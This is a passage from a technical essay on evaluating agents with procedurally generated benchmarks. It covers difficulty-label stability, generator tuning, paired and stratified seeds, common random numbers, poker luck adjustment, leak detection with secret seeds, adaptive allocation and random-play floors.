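Two independent tests both give the label with probability q², and at least one does with probability 2q − q². Adding these up over all problems and dividing the first total by the second gives the expected overlap. Here is the calculation for an invented set of 300 problems:

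| True success rate | Problems | Chance of the label "hard" | Expected on both lists | Expected on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150 | 100% | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| 5% | 50 | 93% | 42.9 | 49.7 |
| 10% | 50 | 60% | 18.0 | 42.0 |
| 15% | 50 | 27% | 3.7 | 23.5 |
| All | 300 | | 214.6 | 265.3 |

The overlap is 214.6 / 265.3, or 0.81, even though neither the model nor the problems changed. Nearly all the disagreement comes from problems with success rates of 10% and 15%. Chakma and colleagues did the same calculation with success rates estimated from their data and got 0.800, almost exactly the overlap they had measured.

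They also calculated how many attempts a stable list would need. Eight attempts per problem give an overlap of 0.63, about 40 give 0.80, and reaching 0.90 would take a projected 242. These numbers depend on how many problems lie near the threshold, so another benchmark could need far fewer attempts or far more.

Combining several noisy labels can work less well than pooling the attempts behind them. Splitting 128 attempts into four blocks of 32 and requiring the label "hard" in every block gave an overlap of 0.791, while pooling all 128 before applying the threshold gave 0.877. The stricter rule also changes what "hard" means, since a problem with a true success rate of 10% gets the label in all four blocks only 13% of the time. The original claim was partly right. The "unlearnable" problems did improve, but at about a third of the rate of the learnable ones.

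### Tuning a generator to a target

A designer can adjust a generator's settings, test a reference agent on the results, and repeat until the success rate is close to a target. Choi and colleagues did this for their puzzles, aiming for success rates within 10 points of 75%, 50% and 25% on 100 instances each. All 51 difficulty levels they tuned directly ended up in range. When they later generated new instances for six puzzle types, 20 of 24 levels stayed in range, and the other four missed by at most seven points. Such misses are expected, since the standard error is up to five points.

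*Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) describes BeTaL, a method in which a language model adjusts the generator's settings. This "designer" model receives a description of the generator, its parameters, the target success rate and the results so far. It proposes new settings, the generator builds a small batch of problems, and the agent under test attempts them. After ten rounds, the program returns the settings that produced the success rate closest to the target.

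Dsouza and colleagues tried this on three tasks:

- In *arithmetic sequences*, the agent finds a series of operations that turns one number into another.
- In *spatial reasoning*, it tracks particles on a board while both the particles and the board move and rotate.
- In the *airline* task, based on the customer-service test τ-bench, it uses software tools to book flights.

The designer was GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Grok 4, the agent was o4-mini, and the targets were 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. One baseline searched settings at random and often tried variants of settings that had worked. Two others took several proposals from the designer and selected the best, one by testing the agent on them and the other by using a predictor trained on earlier results.

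The table shows the average distance from the target on a new, usually larger, set of problems. Ranges cover the three designers. The last column shows the average distance expected by chance from a perfectly tuned generator, calculated from the test set sizes.

| Task | Random search | Best proposal, tested | Best proposal, predicted | BeTaL | Chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 13.1 | 11.7–21.4 | 22.2–33.1 | 8.3–11.8 | 3.8 |
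| Spatial | 8.4 | 29.8–31.1 | 31.2–33.8 | 5.0–7.4 | 1.5 |
| Airline | 21.3 | 10.0–20.8 | 9.7–20.2 | 7.7–13.2 | 4.7 |

BeTaL had the smallest average error for every designer on every task. Its error was smaller than the best baseline's by a factor of 1.1 to 1.8, though Dsouza and colleagues describe a two- to fourfold improvement over the baselines. With three repetitions, the uncertainty is also large. For GPT-5 on the spatial task, the average error was 5.3 points with a 95% margin of 12.8.

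Feedback from real attempts seems essential. When GPT-5 had to choose settings from a single prompt, it missed by 28 points on arithmetic and 45 on the spatial task, which was worse than choosing settings at random.

The feedback can be misleading if the batches are small. The arithmetic search used only ten problems per round. Suppose every setting it tries has a true success rate of 40%, and the target is 50%. There is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten rounds will show exactly five successes, in which case the search would report a perfect match. In eight of the nine combinations of designer and task, BeTaL's error was larger on the new problems than in the search. A designer should therefore test the chosen settings again on new instances.

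Agents don't reliably do this on their own. *AutoDataBench* (2026) examined five agents that wrote tasks for a target model. All five repeatedly estimated the pass rate from one attempt, made one large change and submitted the task without testing it again. If a single attempt takes much of the available time, even a careful agent can't complete the loop.

### Keeping only the middle

Designers often aim for a success rate near 50% because attempts with uncertain outcomes give the most information about ability. In the Rasch model, the information from one attempt is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of success. This is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and 0.09 at 90%, so an attempt at a medium instance gives almost three times as much information as an attempt at an easy one. Ge and colleagues used this rule to choose tasks one at a time for new agents. It helped most at the start, and after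 about 40 tasks random selection did about as well.

Choosing tasks for each agent in turn is different from permanently discarding everything that a reference panel finds easy or hard. A permanent filter can create a gap between equally good agents, as in this invented example:

| Kind of instance | Number | Reference agent solves | New agent solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open rooms | 100 | 95% | 40% |
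| Mazes | 100 | 50% | 40% |
| Locked doors | 100 | 5% | 70% |

Both agents solve 50% of the full set. If the designer keeps only the mazes, where the reference agent solves about 50%, the reference agent leads 50% to 40%. If the designer drops only the open rooms because the reference agent finds them too easy, the new agent leads 55% to 27.5%. A filter based on one agent's results can favour or penalise that agent, depending on which instances it removes.

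Filtering can also hide progress. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty that contains no questions, the improvement can go completely undetected, however many times the model takes the test. Such gaps exist even without filtering. The largest in HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, covers 16.5% of the difficulty range. A filter that keeps only mid-difficulty questions adds a gap at each end. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* avoids this by picking informative tasks within each difficulty band, a form of stratified sampling.

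### When a new kind of agent arrives

These problems are part of a broader objection that measured difficulty is circular. The panel's results determine which instances are labeled hard, and the evaluator then uses those labels to judge agents that may find different instances hard.

*Agentick* (2026) tests several kinds of agent on 37 generated tasks at four difficulty levels, with 25 instances of each task at each level. An agent trained with PPO solved 60.6% of the easy instances, compared with 49.4% for the language model GPT-5 mini. On the "expert" instances, the PPO agent solved 10.4% and GPT-5 mini solved 18.9%. In a test made up only of these two levels, the PPO agent would outscore GPT-5 mini only if more than 43% of the instances were easy.

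Item response theory with a single ability per agent can't reproduce this pattern. With positive discrimination, greater ability raises the chance of success on every instance, so the agent with greater ability should lead at both levels. Fitting one scale to both agents would give an ability estimate for each, but the estimates wouldn't show the most important difference between them.

The order of difficulty carries over from one language model to another better than success rates do. In NOLLI, accuracy fell from the easy to the hard level in 255 of 300 combinations of model and task, excluding three models that solved almost nothing. But on a Korean cipher, Gemini 3 Flash solved 55% of instances, GPT-5.5 solved 94%, and Qwen3.5-27B solved none at any level. The three levels therefore show little about what makes the cipher hard for GPT-5.5 or Qwen3.5-27B. Dsouza and colleagues also found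 that problems tuned on o4-mini kept roughly the same order of difficulty for two other models. They take this as strong evidence that the problems test fundamental cognitive abilities, but it is weaker than that, because longer sequences of operations could be harder for almost any model, whatever ability they test.

One reply is to use a more varied panel, which needs to include the kinds of agent the benchmark will compare. Sun and colleagues' 12 models vary widely in capability, but all are language models, so their labels might still be wrong for an agent like PPO. If different instances are hard for different kinds of agent, the evaluator can report a separate scale for each kind. The evaluator can also check the difficulty levels with an agent that had no part in setting them. *Ask-E* (2026), which asks language models to write questions in a difficulty range set by two solver models,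 uses a third solver to check that questions for the harder range are harder.

Another reply is to anchor the scale to something that doesn't depend on the panel, such as the length of the shortest route. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reflected, rotated and transposed grid worlds, and swapped the start and goal, all of which leave that length unchanged. It found no significant difference in success across 300 pairs for each change. This mildly supports the anchor, since it shows that orientation matters little, but it doesn't show that longer routes are harder. Such an anchor can fail, as it does for the family-relation puzzles in NOLLI, where the hard puzzles have shorter chains. Its advantage is that it stays fixed, so if agents' success at a given route length rises over the years, the agents have improved. Labels that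 follow the current panel's pass rate would hide that change.

The evaluator can also recalibrate. Choi and colleagues retuned four of their puzzle sets using two other reference models, and the order of difficulty held in seven of eight cross-checks. Before recalibrating for a new kind of agent, the evaluator can test it on some instances of known difficulty. If its success rate falls with difficulty roughly as the formula predicts, the old scale still works. Otherwise, the evaluator needs a new fit that includes enough of the old instances and agents to connect the two scales. Choi and colleagues keep their settings fixed within each version of the benchmark and would release any recalibration as a new version, so that "hard" means the same thing for all scores published under one version.

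The objection applies less to a plain average over instances drawn at random from the generator, because wrong difficulty labels don't change that score. They matter when the evaluator uses them to choose instances, weight results or convert a score into an ability estimate.

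## Choosing the test seeds: shared, stratified or fresh

Even when the difficulty of each instance is known, the evaluator has to decide which instances each agent plays. The evaluator can give two agents the same instances or separate draws, fix the mix of easy and hard instances or leave it to chance, and use public seeds or new ones. These choices can change the number of instances a comparison needs more than tenfold.

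### The same instances or separate draws

The toy agent from earlier wins 90% of attempts on easy instances and 30% on hard ones. Suppose a rival is 5 percentage points better on both kinds. The generator makes both kinds equally often, so the agents' overall success rates are 60% and 65%. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the 5% significance level.

A measured gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. If each instance contributes a variance V to the measured gap, K instances give a standard error of √(V/K), so

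K = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / 0.05² ≈ 3,140 × V

With separate draws, V is the sum of the two agents' variances. For a single pass/fail attempt, the variances are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, so V is 0.4675 and each agent needs 1,468 instances.

In a *paired evaluation*, both agents play the same instances, and the evaluator averages the differences between their results. A difference is 1 if only the rival wins, −1 if only the first agent wins, and 0 otherwise. The rival alone wins on 9.5% of easy instances and 24.5% of hard ones, an average of 17%. The first agent alone wins on 4.5% and 19.5%, an average of 12%. The results differ on 29% of instances, so V is 0.29 − 0.05² = 0.2875, and 903 instances are enough.

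Sharing instances removes the between-instance variance, which is 0.09 for each agent. Ten attempts per instance then cut the remaining variance, which comes from luck within instances, to a tenth. V falls to 0.02875, which requires 91 shared instances. With separate draws, ten attempts don't reduce the agents' combined between-instance variance of 0.18, so V is 0.20875 and each agent needs 656 instances.

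| Design | Instances per agent, one attempt each | Instances per agent, ten attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Separate draws | 1,468 | 656 |
| Half of the instances shared | 1,186 | 373 |
| All instances shared | 903 | 91 |
| Separate draws, half easy and half hard | 903 | 91 |

Repeating attempts on shared instances reduces the number of instances needed but not the total number of attempts, since 91 instances with 10 attempts each require about as many attempts as 903 instances with one attempt each. Repetition is worthwhile when instances take a lot of resources to build or when only a small fixed set exists.

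Sharing instances makes the estimated gap between two agents more precise, but not their individual scores. With 91 shared instances and ten attempts, the standard error is 1.8 points for the gap and 3.4 points for each agent's own score. Two agents' error bars on a leaderboard can therefore overlap widely even when there is strong evidence that one agent is better.

### Fixing the mix of easy and hard

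*Stratified sampling* means drawing a fixed number of instances from each difficulty band. With K instances drawn at random, the variance of one agent's score is 0.24/K. Drawing exactly half of the instances from each band reduces this to 0.15/K, because it removes the 0.09 due to chance variation in the number of easy instances and leaves only the within-instance variance of 0.15. Since 0.15 is 62.5% of 0.24, the evaluator needs 37.5% fewer instances for the same precision.

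In the toy case, stratified separate draws do as well as shared instances because the two bands capture every difference in difficulty, which real bands don't. If one label in five is wrong, the agent's success rates in the bands labelled easy and hard are 78% and 42%, and the saving from stratifying falls from 37.5% to 13.5%. Wrong labels don't affect the saving from sharing instances, because sharing doesn't use labels.

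The evaluator must also weight each band by how often the generator produces it. If 80% of the generator's instances are easy, the toy agent's true score is 78%, but a plain average over equal numbers of easy and hard ones would give 60%. With the right weights, the evaluator can safely take more instances from a band where results vary more. In the toy example, taking 60% of the instances from the hard band would reduce the number needed by only another 4%.

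### Two robots and a set of shelves

The choice between shared and separate draws matters more in physical tests, because somebody has to build every instance by hand. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses layouts of IKEA's KALLAX shelf as its instances. A program turns a seed into a plan for a grid of 3 by 4 compartments. In the experiments, the program left six compartments empty and filled the others with inserts such as doors and drawers. Any laboratory can rebuild the shelf from the plan.

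The team tested two robots in laboratories in two countries: Stretch 3, a wheeled robot from Hello Robot, and Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics fitted with an arm. Each robot had to open doors and drawers by at least 10 centimetres. They made 568 attempts in all:

| Task | Robot | Layouts | Attempts | Success | Success on shared layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Spot | 6 | 62 | 71.1% | 86.3% |
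| Doors | Stretch | 7 | 130 | 18.0% | 12.8% |
| Drawers | Spot | 6 | 88 | 87.9% | 92.7% |
| Drawers | Stretch | 8 | 288 | 63.5% | 58.1% |

Spot did better than Stretch on both tasks, but a smaller study could have ranked Stretch higher on drawers. Gläßer and colleagues also calculated scores from three small subsets of layouts for each robot. On drawers, Spot scored 65.0%, 87.5% and 100%, and Stretch scored 51.3%, 61.9% and 70.7%. Stretch ranks higher in only one of the nine possible pairings, when its best subset is compared with Spot's worst. No pairing reverses the much larger gap for doors.

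They then calculated how large a true gap would have to be for a study of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it at a 10% significance level. With separate layouts, the gap would have to be 33.3 points for doors and 23.2 for drawers. With half of the layouts shared, it would have to be 25.6 and 18.3 points. The observed gaps, 53.1 points for doors and 24.4 for drawers, were larger than required under both designs.

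The drawer result depends somewhat on the lenient significance level. At the usual 5%, the detectable gap with separate layouts would be about 26 points, slightly more than the observed gap of 24.4 points. The observed gap is still significant at that level (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 44.6 points), but if the true gap is 24.4 points, a repeat of the study would miss it about a quarter of the time.

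### When an instance suits one agent better

The mixed design rests on a formula for the variance of the gap. If p is the fraction of layouts that both robots share, then

Var(gap) = 2 × [(1 − p)σ_B² + σ_W²/J] / K

Here σ_B² is the variance between layouts, and σ_W²/J is the variance from luck that remains after J attempts. Sharing every layout removes the first term. The reported margins fit this formula if differences between layouts make up about four fifths of the variance in a layout's score.

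The formula assumes that a difficult layout lowers both robots' success rates by the same amount. That is doubtful for robots with different bodies, since a low drawer might be awkward for one and easy for the other. In the table, Spot did better on the shared layouts than its overall average in both tasks, while Stretch did worse in both. Under the formula's assumption, both robots' scores should have moved in the same direction, so these results don't support it, though with so few layouts the difference could be chance.

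Adding an interaction term corrects the formula. Write robot R's score on layout s as

y_Rs = μ_R + a_s + c_Rs + e_Rs

where a_s is how easy the layout is for both robots, c_Rs is how well it suits this robot in particular, and e_Rs is luck. Subtracting one robot's score from the other's cancels a_s but not the two c terms. If the robots' true success rates vary equally across layouts and have a correlation of ρ, the variance becomes

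Var(gap) = 2 × [(1 − ρp)σ_B² + σ_W²/J] / K

The original formula is the special case ρ = 1. If ρ is 0.5, sharing half of the layouts reduces the detectable gap only to about 29.7 points for doors and 20.9 for drawers, so slightly more than half of the benefit is lost. If ρ is zero, sharing doesn't reduce the gap at all, and if ρ is negative, sharing makes the comparison less precise.

Gläßer and colleagues also describe a more detailed statistical model as a check. It lets the gap between the robots vary between doors and drawers but not between layouts, so it would not reveal the problem. A pilot in which both robots attempted the same layouts several times would reveal it.

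An interaction also limits how far repeated attempts can reduce the number of instances needed. Suppose the toy rival wins 80% of attempts on easy instances and 50% on hard ones. Its average is still 65%, but it is 10 points worse on easy instances and 20 points better on hard ones. With ten attempts per agent on each instance, the comparison needs 183 shared instances instead of 91, and more attempts cannot reduce this below 71.

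Another weakness of the mixed design is that it takes a plain average over all of an agent's instances. In the original toy case, with ten attempts and half of the instances shared, each agent needs 373 instances. About 187 of these are shared, although 91 shared instances would be enough by themselves, so averaging in the separate half makes the estimate worse. The evaluator should give the shared half more weight and use the separate half mainly to check that agents have not adapted to instances they knew in advance. Gläßer and colleagues give this risk as their reason for not sharing every instance.

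One researcher rebuilt the shared layouts in both laboratories. Independent teams might build the same layout slightly differently, which would weaken the correlation that sharing relies on.

### The same seed can bring different luck

Two agents that start on identical maps may still have different luck during play, because many games take all their random numbers from one stream. Suppose the stream begins 0.62, 0.08, 0.91, and a chest contains treasure if its number is below 0.1. An agent that attacks a rat on the way uses 0.62 for the attack and 0.08 for the chest, so it finds treasure. An agent that walks past the rat uses 0.62 for the chest and finds nothing. From then on, the two agents' random events no longer match.

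Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, describe the same problem in epidemic simulations. A researcher runs one with and without a vaccine, using the same seed. Even if the vaccine has no effect, checking whether it worked uses up a random number, so everyone the program processes afterwards gets a different number and different people fall ill.

This doesn't bias either average over many seeds, but it makes the comparison less precise. For two scores X and Y,

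Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

Shared luck makes the covariance positive, and mismatched random numbers bring it back toward zero.

In the toy case, suppose both agents get the same random number between 0 and 1 on each attempt, and an agent wins if the number is below its success rate. The rival then wins every time the first agent does, and on another 5% of instances. V falls from 0.2875 to 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.0475, and the number of shared instances needed falls from 903 to 150, with one attempt each. The reduction will be smaller for language models, because the evaluator usually can't match the models' own random choices.

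The simplest remedy is to use separate streams for different kinds of event, as Slay the Spire does. Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup, a game with generated dungeons, once used a single stream for both play and level building, so any change in a player's actions could produce completely different levels later, as a developer explains in the game's *What is seeding?*.

Separating the two streams was not enough, because the game built each level only when the player entered it. Suppose levels 3 and 4 would each generate the monster Sigmund, who can appear only once. He will be on whichever level the player visits first, and the other level may be completely different as a result. The developers solved most of this by letting the game build the whole dungeon in advance.

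In April 2025, StephenOman (2025) added a similar option to the NetHack Learning Environment, which lets artificial agents play the dungeon game NetHack. Level generation now has a separate seed, so the dungeon can stay the same while combat remains random. But all levels still draw from one stream of random numbers, so two agents that visit levels in a different order could get different dungeons.

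Separate streams also leave mismatches within each kind of event. If one agent fights an extra battle, all its later battles use different random numbers from the other agent's. In the disease simulations of *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) gave each type of decision its own stream, but also moved every stream to a fixed position at each time step and gave each simulated person a fixed place in the list of numbers. For some applications, this reduced the number of simulations needed more than tenfold.

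Buffalo and colleagues do without streams altogether. They calculate each random number directly from the seed and a label for the event:

U = g(seed, event label)

The chest in room 7 would then get the same number whatever happened earlier. The designer must still decide which events count as the same, such as whether two agents should have the same luck on their third attack if they are fighting different monsters. Buffalo and colleagues argue that this is a modelling decision that software can't make automatically.

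### Duplicate deals and luck-adjusted scores

Simulation researchers call this approach *common random numbers*, and Klein and colleagues trace it to the 1950s. Duplicate bridge uses the same idea. Several tables play identical deals, and each partnership's score depends on how it did compared with others who held the same cards.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-player version of shared seeds in Game Arena, a platform from Google DeepMind and Kaggle where language models play against each other. When the starting position or role could matter, two models can play twice from the same seed, swapping sides between games. In poker, duplicated hands cancel the advantage of position.

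When duplication isn't possible, for example because a human player would remember the cards, an analyst can instead estimate how lucky each player was and adjust the score. Suppose a player is equally likely to get a strong or a weak hand. Before the match, the analyst guesses that these are worth +8 and −4 chips, an average of +2. The analyst then subtracts 6 chips from the result of a strong hand and adds 6 to the result of a weak one, because their estimated values are 6 above and 6 below the average. If the player wins 9 chips with the strong hand and loses 3 with the weak one, both adjusted results are 3, the player's true average.

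The guesses don't have to be accurate. With guesses of +2 and 0, the adjusted results would be 8 and −2, which still average 3 but vary more. The adjustments average zero whatever the guesses are, as long as the analyst knows the probabilities of the cards and fixes the guesses in advance.

*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) extends this method to players' own random choices. Good poker requires some randomness, such as occasional bluffing, and a bluff can succeed or fail by luck. The same adjustment applies if the analyst knows how often the player would have made each choice. AIVAT also averages over the other private hands the player could have held, given the opponent's cards and the actions taken.

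The motivation for AIVAT was a match in which four professionals played 80,000 hands against the program Claudico over seven days. Claudico lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. In tests on no-limit Texas hold'em, adjusting for the cards alone reduced the standard deviation by 18%, which cuts the number of hands needed for the same precision by about a third. Full AIVAT, with one player's strategy known, reduced the standard deviation by 68%, which cuts the number of hands by about 90%.

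AIVAT is therefore most useful when the evaluator controls one of the players. GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard*, for example, ranks outside agents by their AIVAT-adjusted winnings against the company's own program.

Choosing the guesses after seeing the results can produce almost any conclusion. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, showed this using 10,000 hands played by professionals and the poker program Pluribus. When they chose guesses that minimised the variance in those hands, every player appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger forced bet). That win rate would be absurdly high for anyone, and the players cannot all win at once. Other guesses could make the same player look like a clear winner or a clear loser.

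The same adjustment can work for the difficulty of instances. An evaluator could train a program to predict success from a maze's features, average the predictions over a million unplayed mazes, and adjust an agent's score by how much easier or harder than that average the program rated the agent's mazes. In the toy case, a perfect predictor would reduce the number of instances needed by 37.5%, the same as stratified sampling. The evaluator must fix the predictor before testing the agent, for the same reason as in poker.

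### Public seeds or fresh ones

Fixed public seeds let researchers test a new agent on the same instances that older agents played and compare results instance by instance without rerunning the older agents. This requires detailed records of the earlier runs as well as the seeds. BalatroBench, which ranks language models by the average round they reach in the card game Balatro, offers all its run data for download.

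As with Slay the Spire, the seeds alone may not be enough to reproduce the test instances. DCSS sometimes built different dungeons from the same seed on different computers, partly because the computers rounded decimal numbers differently or called the program's functions in a different order. Publishing the finished instances too is therefore safer.

The drawback of public instances is that agents can learn them, as the Brute did with Atari games, and the people who build agents can adapt to them. BalatroBench has a second leaderboard for strategies that contributors write for a fixed model. On any leaderboard of this kind, someone who knew the seeds could write a strategy that helps only in those games.

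Public seeds also make it easy to report only the best result. Suppose someone runs the toy agent through the same 20 instances ten times and reports the highest score. The standard error from luck within instances is 8.7 points, and the best of ten results is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The reported score will average about 73%, although the true rate is 60%.

Fresh seeds don't solve this if entrants can choose them. The best of ten separate draws of 20 instances would average about 77%. Someone else must draw the seeds and record every run. For this reason, Gläßer and colleagues assume a central service, such as a website.

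An organiser can combine fresh seeds with paired evaluation by waiting until everyone has submitted their agents, then drawing new seeds and running every agent on them, including older agents. This costs more, and older models may no longer be available. In Game Arena, six models were retired in early October 2026, which left 293 of 6,972 combinations of two models and a game unplayed.

### Testing for leaked instances

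A generator also lets evaluators test whether a model has memorised public instances. They publish one set of seeds and keep another secret, using the same generator and settings for both. If a later model does clearly better on the public set, it may have trained on those instances. In a fixed dataset, the secret questions might be harder, but here both sets come from the same distribution.

To detect a leak that raises the toy agent's score from 60% to 65%, the test needs 1,468 instances in each set with one attempt each, the same number as for comparing two agents on separate draws. With 100 instances in each set, a leak would have to add about 18 points to be detected.

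The evaluator can make the comparison more precise by also testing an older model, one that predates the public set's publication, on both sets. If the public set is easier, the older model will do better on it too, and the evaluator can subtract that difference. In the toy case, suppose the two models are equally good apart from a leak that adds 5 points to the newer model's score on every public instance. With ten attempts per instance, testing the older model as well reduces the number of instances needed per set from 656 to 185. The reduction will be smaller if different instances are hard for each model.

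A positive result could mean that the public instances were in the training data, or that developers adjusted prompts or tools until the agent did well on the public seeds. Either would produce the same gap and inflate the score on the public set, but the remedies would be different.

A negative result is also ambiguous, even with enough instances. If a developer trained the model on thousands of other seeds from the same generator, its scores would rise equally on both sets. Whether that counts as cheating depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. With a generator as small as the 3-by-3 grid, the two sets may also share many instances, which would hide a leak.

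The secret set doesn't stay secret indefinitely, because testing a model through a company's servers reveals the instances to that company. Evaluators who repeat the test over several years should therefore draw new secret seeds each time.

### Letting results decide what to test next

So far, the evaluator has chosen the number of instances in advance. An adaptive design starts with a few games for each pair of agents and adds more only where it is still unclear which agent is better.

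Plomecka and colleagues use this approach in Game Arena, which compared 39 language models in ten games. For each game, their program estimates every model's strength with the Rasch formula, using the opponent's strength in place of an instance's difficulty. From the estimated gap and its standard error, the program calculates its confidence q that it has the two models in the right order. Up to 95% confidence, the pair keeps its full quota of games. Above that, the program keeps only a fraction

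1 − ((q − 0.95) / 0.05)³

of the quota. At 98% confidence this is 78%, and at 99% it is 49%. If later results lower the confidence, the quota goes up again.

The program used 147,015 games, 61.7% fewer than the 384,200 needed to give every pair its full quota. Closely matched pairs used 96% of their quotas, and very unequal pairs used about 16%. But Plomecka and colleagues set the quotas for practical reasons rather than by calculating how many games were necessary, so giving every pair a smaller quota would also have reduced the total.

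A better test compares adaptive allocation with equal allocation of the same number of games. They tried this with results from an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played 6,120 games. The adaptive program used 1,462 of these games and put 1.10% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 2.08% for equal allocation. It identified the same top five models as the full tournament in every trial, while equal allocation did so in 54.5% of trials. Chess is the only game for which they have made this comparison on recorded games.

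Adaptive testing risks stopping after a lucky streak. In simulations, this rarely mattered, since 99.87% of the pairs with confidence above 95% were in the right order. Results were worse in two team games, where the program counted each game as four independent results. In simulations of one, 1.68% of the confident pairs were in the wrong order, compared with 0.26% when each game counted once.

An evaluator can also choose instances adaptively, as Ge and colleagues did, by giving each agent those it has about a 50% chance of solving. Agents then play different instances, and if the method works well, they all succeed about half the time, so their success rates are almost useless for ranking them. The comparison depends entirely on the difficulty scale, which may be wrong for a new kind of agent.

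Adding more shared instances for pairs that are still unresolved avoids this problem. But an evaluator who tests for significance at the 5% level after every batch will find a false difference more than 5% of the time, so the threshold has to be stricter.

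## Reference points and summaries: random play, best play and the hardest instances

An agent that solves 40% of a set of generated mazes may be doing well or badly. If random moves solve 35% of the same mazes and a good program solves all of them, the agent has learned very little. If random moves solve 2% and the best known program solves 45%, the agent is doing nearly as well as any known program. More test seeds would make the 40% estimate more precise, but they wouldn't distinguish these cases.

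### Between random play and best play

The usual remedy is a *normalised score*:

normalised score = (agent − floor) / (best − floor)

The *random floor* is the score of an agent that acts uniformly at random on the same instances. On a scale where the random floor is 0 and the best attainable performance is 1, the two agents above score 0.08 and 0.88.

Measuring the random-play score takes minutes, because the evaluator only has to run a random agent through the same test program. The best possible score can be harder to get. In eleven of Procgen's sixteen games, it follows easily from the rules. For CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber, Cobbe and colleagues generated many levels and averaged the highest reward available in each. For StarPilot and FruitBot, they trained PPO for 8 billion steps, forty times the usual length, and used its score. A better agent could exceed PPO's score and get a normalized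 score above 1. If some instances are unsolvable, the true maximum is lower than the one derived from the rules.

It is tempting to normalise each instance separately, to correct for its difficulty. This fails when the floor and the best score are close together, as in this invented example:

| | Long maze | One-step maze | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random floor | 10% | 96% | 53% |
| Best | 100% | 100% | 100% |
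| Agent | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Normalised score | 0.67 | −1.50 | −0.42 |

The agent looks worse than chance overall because of a 6-point shortfall on the trivial one-step maze. If the evaluator makes ten attempts at each maze, one extra failure lowers the normalised score by 0.11 on the long maze and by 2.5 on the one-step maze. On an unsolvable maze, the formula divides by zero. Averaging the raw scores before normalising gives a much more sensible result, (80 − 53) / (100 − 53) = 0.57.

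Whole games can also distort an average. Many papers divide each Procgen score by PPO's score in that game. Suppose PPO scores 1 in one game and 10 in another, and a new method scores 4 and 10. The average ratio is 2.5, although the method beat PPO in only one game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that a few games can dominate such averages, and recommended normalising between each game's estimated minimum and maximum scores instead.

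### Eight games against a random floor

Keshari measured the random-play floor in eight Procgen games. Keshari trained six PPO agents per game (two network designs, three training seeds each) on 200 levels for 8 million steps, about a third of the standard length for the easy setting. Each agent then played 384 episodes on held-out levels, spread over three seeded draws, and a random agent played the same draws.

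Keshari tested every agent under two *action-selection rules*. The network gives each of the 15 actions a probability. *Sampling* picks an action at random according to those probabilities, as in training, while the *greedy* rule always takes the most probable action. The table shows average scores on the held-out levels. The last column compares the sampled score with the floor, after a correction for testing eight games.

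| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy | Sampled agent against chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | Above |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | Above |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | Inconclusive |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | Above |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | Above |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | Above |
| Bossfight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | Inconclusive |
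| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | No detectable difference |

In Miner, the same six networks scored five times the floor with sampling but only about half the floor with the greedy rule, which put all six below chance. In FruitBot, all six scored higher with the greedy rule than with sampling, so no single correction converts one kind of score into the other.

A greedy agent may do worse than chance because it gets stuck. Procgen's games are deterministic and these networks have no memory, so a greedy agent repeats its action whenever it sees the same image. If it rates walking into a wall slightly above its other actions, it can stay there until time runs out, while an agent that samples its actions soon gets free.

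Another possible cause is that several of the 15 actions do the same thing. In Miner, three of them move left. If each has a probability of 15%, moving left has a total of 45%, but an agent that picks the most probable action would choose a different one with 20%. Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the most probable, which changed the choice in 38% of steps in Miner and 73% in Heist. Scores did not improve significantly in any game. This makes getting stuck the more likely explanation, though Keshari did not test it directly.

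Heist pays 10 points for a completed level and nothing otherwise. The sampled agents therefore completed about 29% of held-out levels, random play 32% and the greedy agents 5%. Longer training did not help on new levels:

| Heist, sampled actions | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random floor | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |
| After 8 million steps | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| After 25 million steps | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |

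The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so training length was not the only change. The gap between training and held-out scores more than doubled because the agents got better at the training levels. Their held-out scores were indistinguishable from chance both times, so the larger gap is not evidence that they had lost any ability to generalise.

The draw of levels also affected a comparison between the two network designs in Heist. After 25 million steps, they averaged about 2.7 and 3.3 on held-out levels. As mentioned earlier, the p-value for this difference ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 across the three draws, so a researcher who used only one draw could have reported a significant difference or none. The designs' gaps differed significantly on every draw, but Keshari considers this weak evidence about generalisation because both held-out scores were close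 to the floor of 3.15.

### How other researchers choose actions

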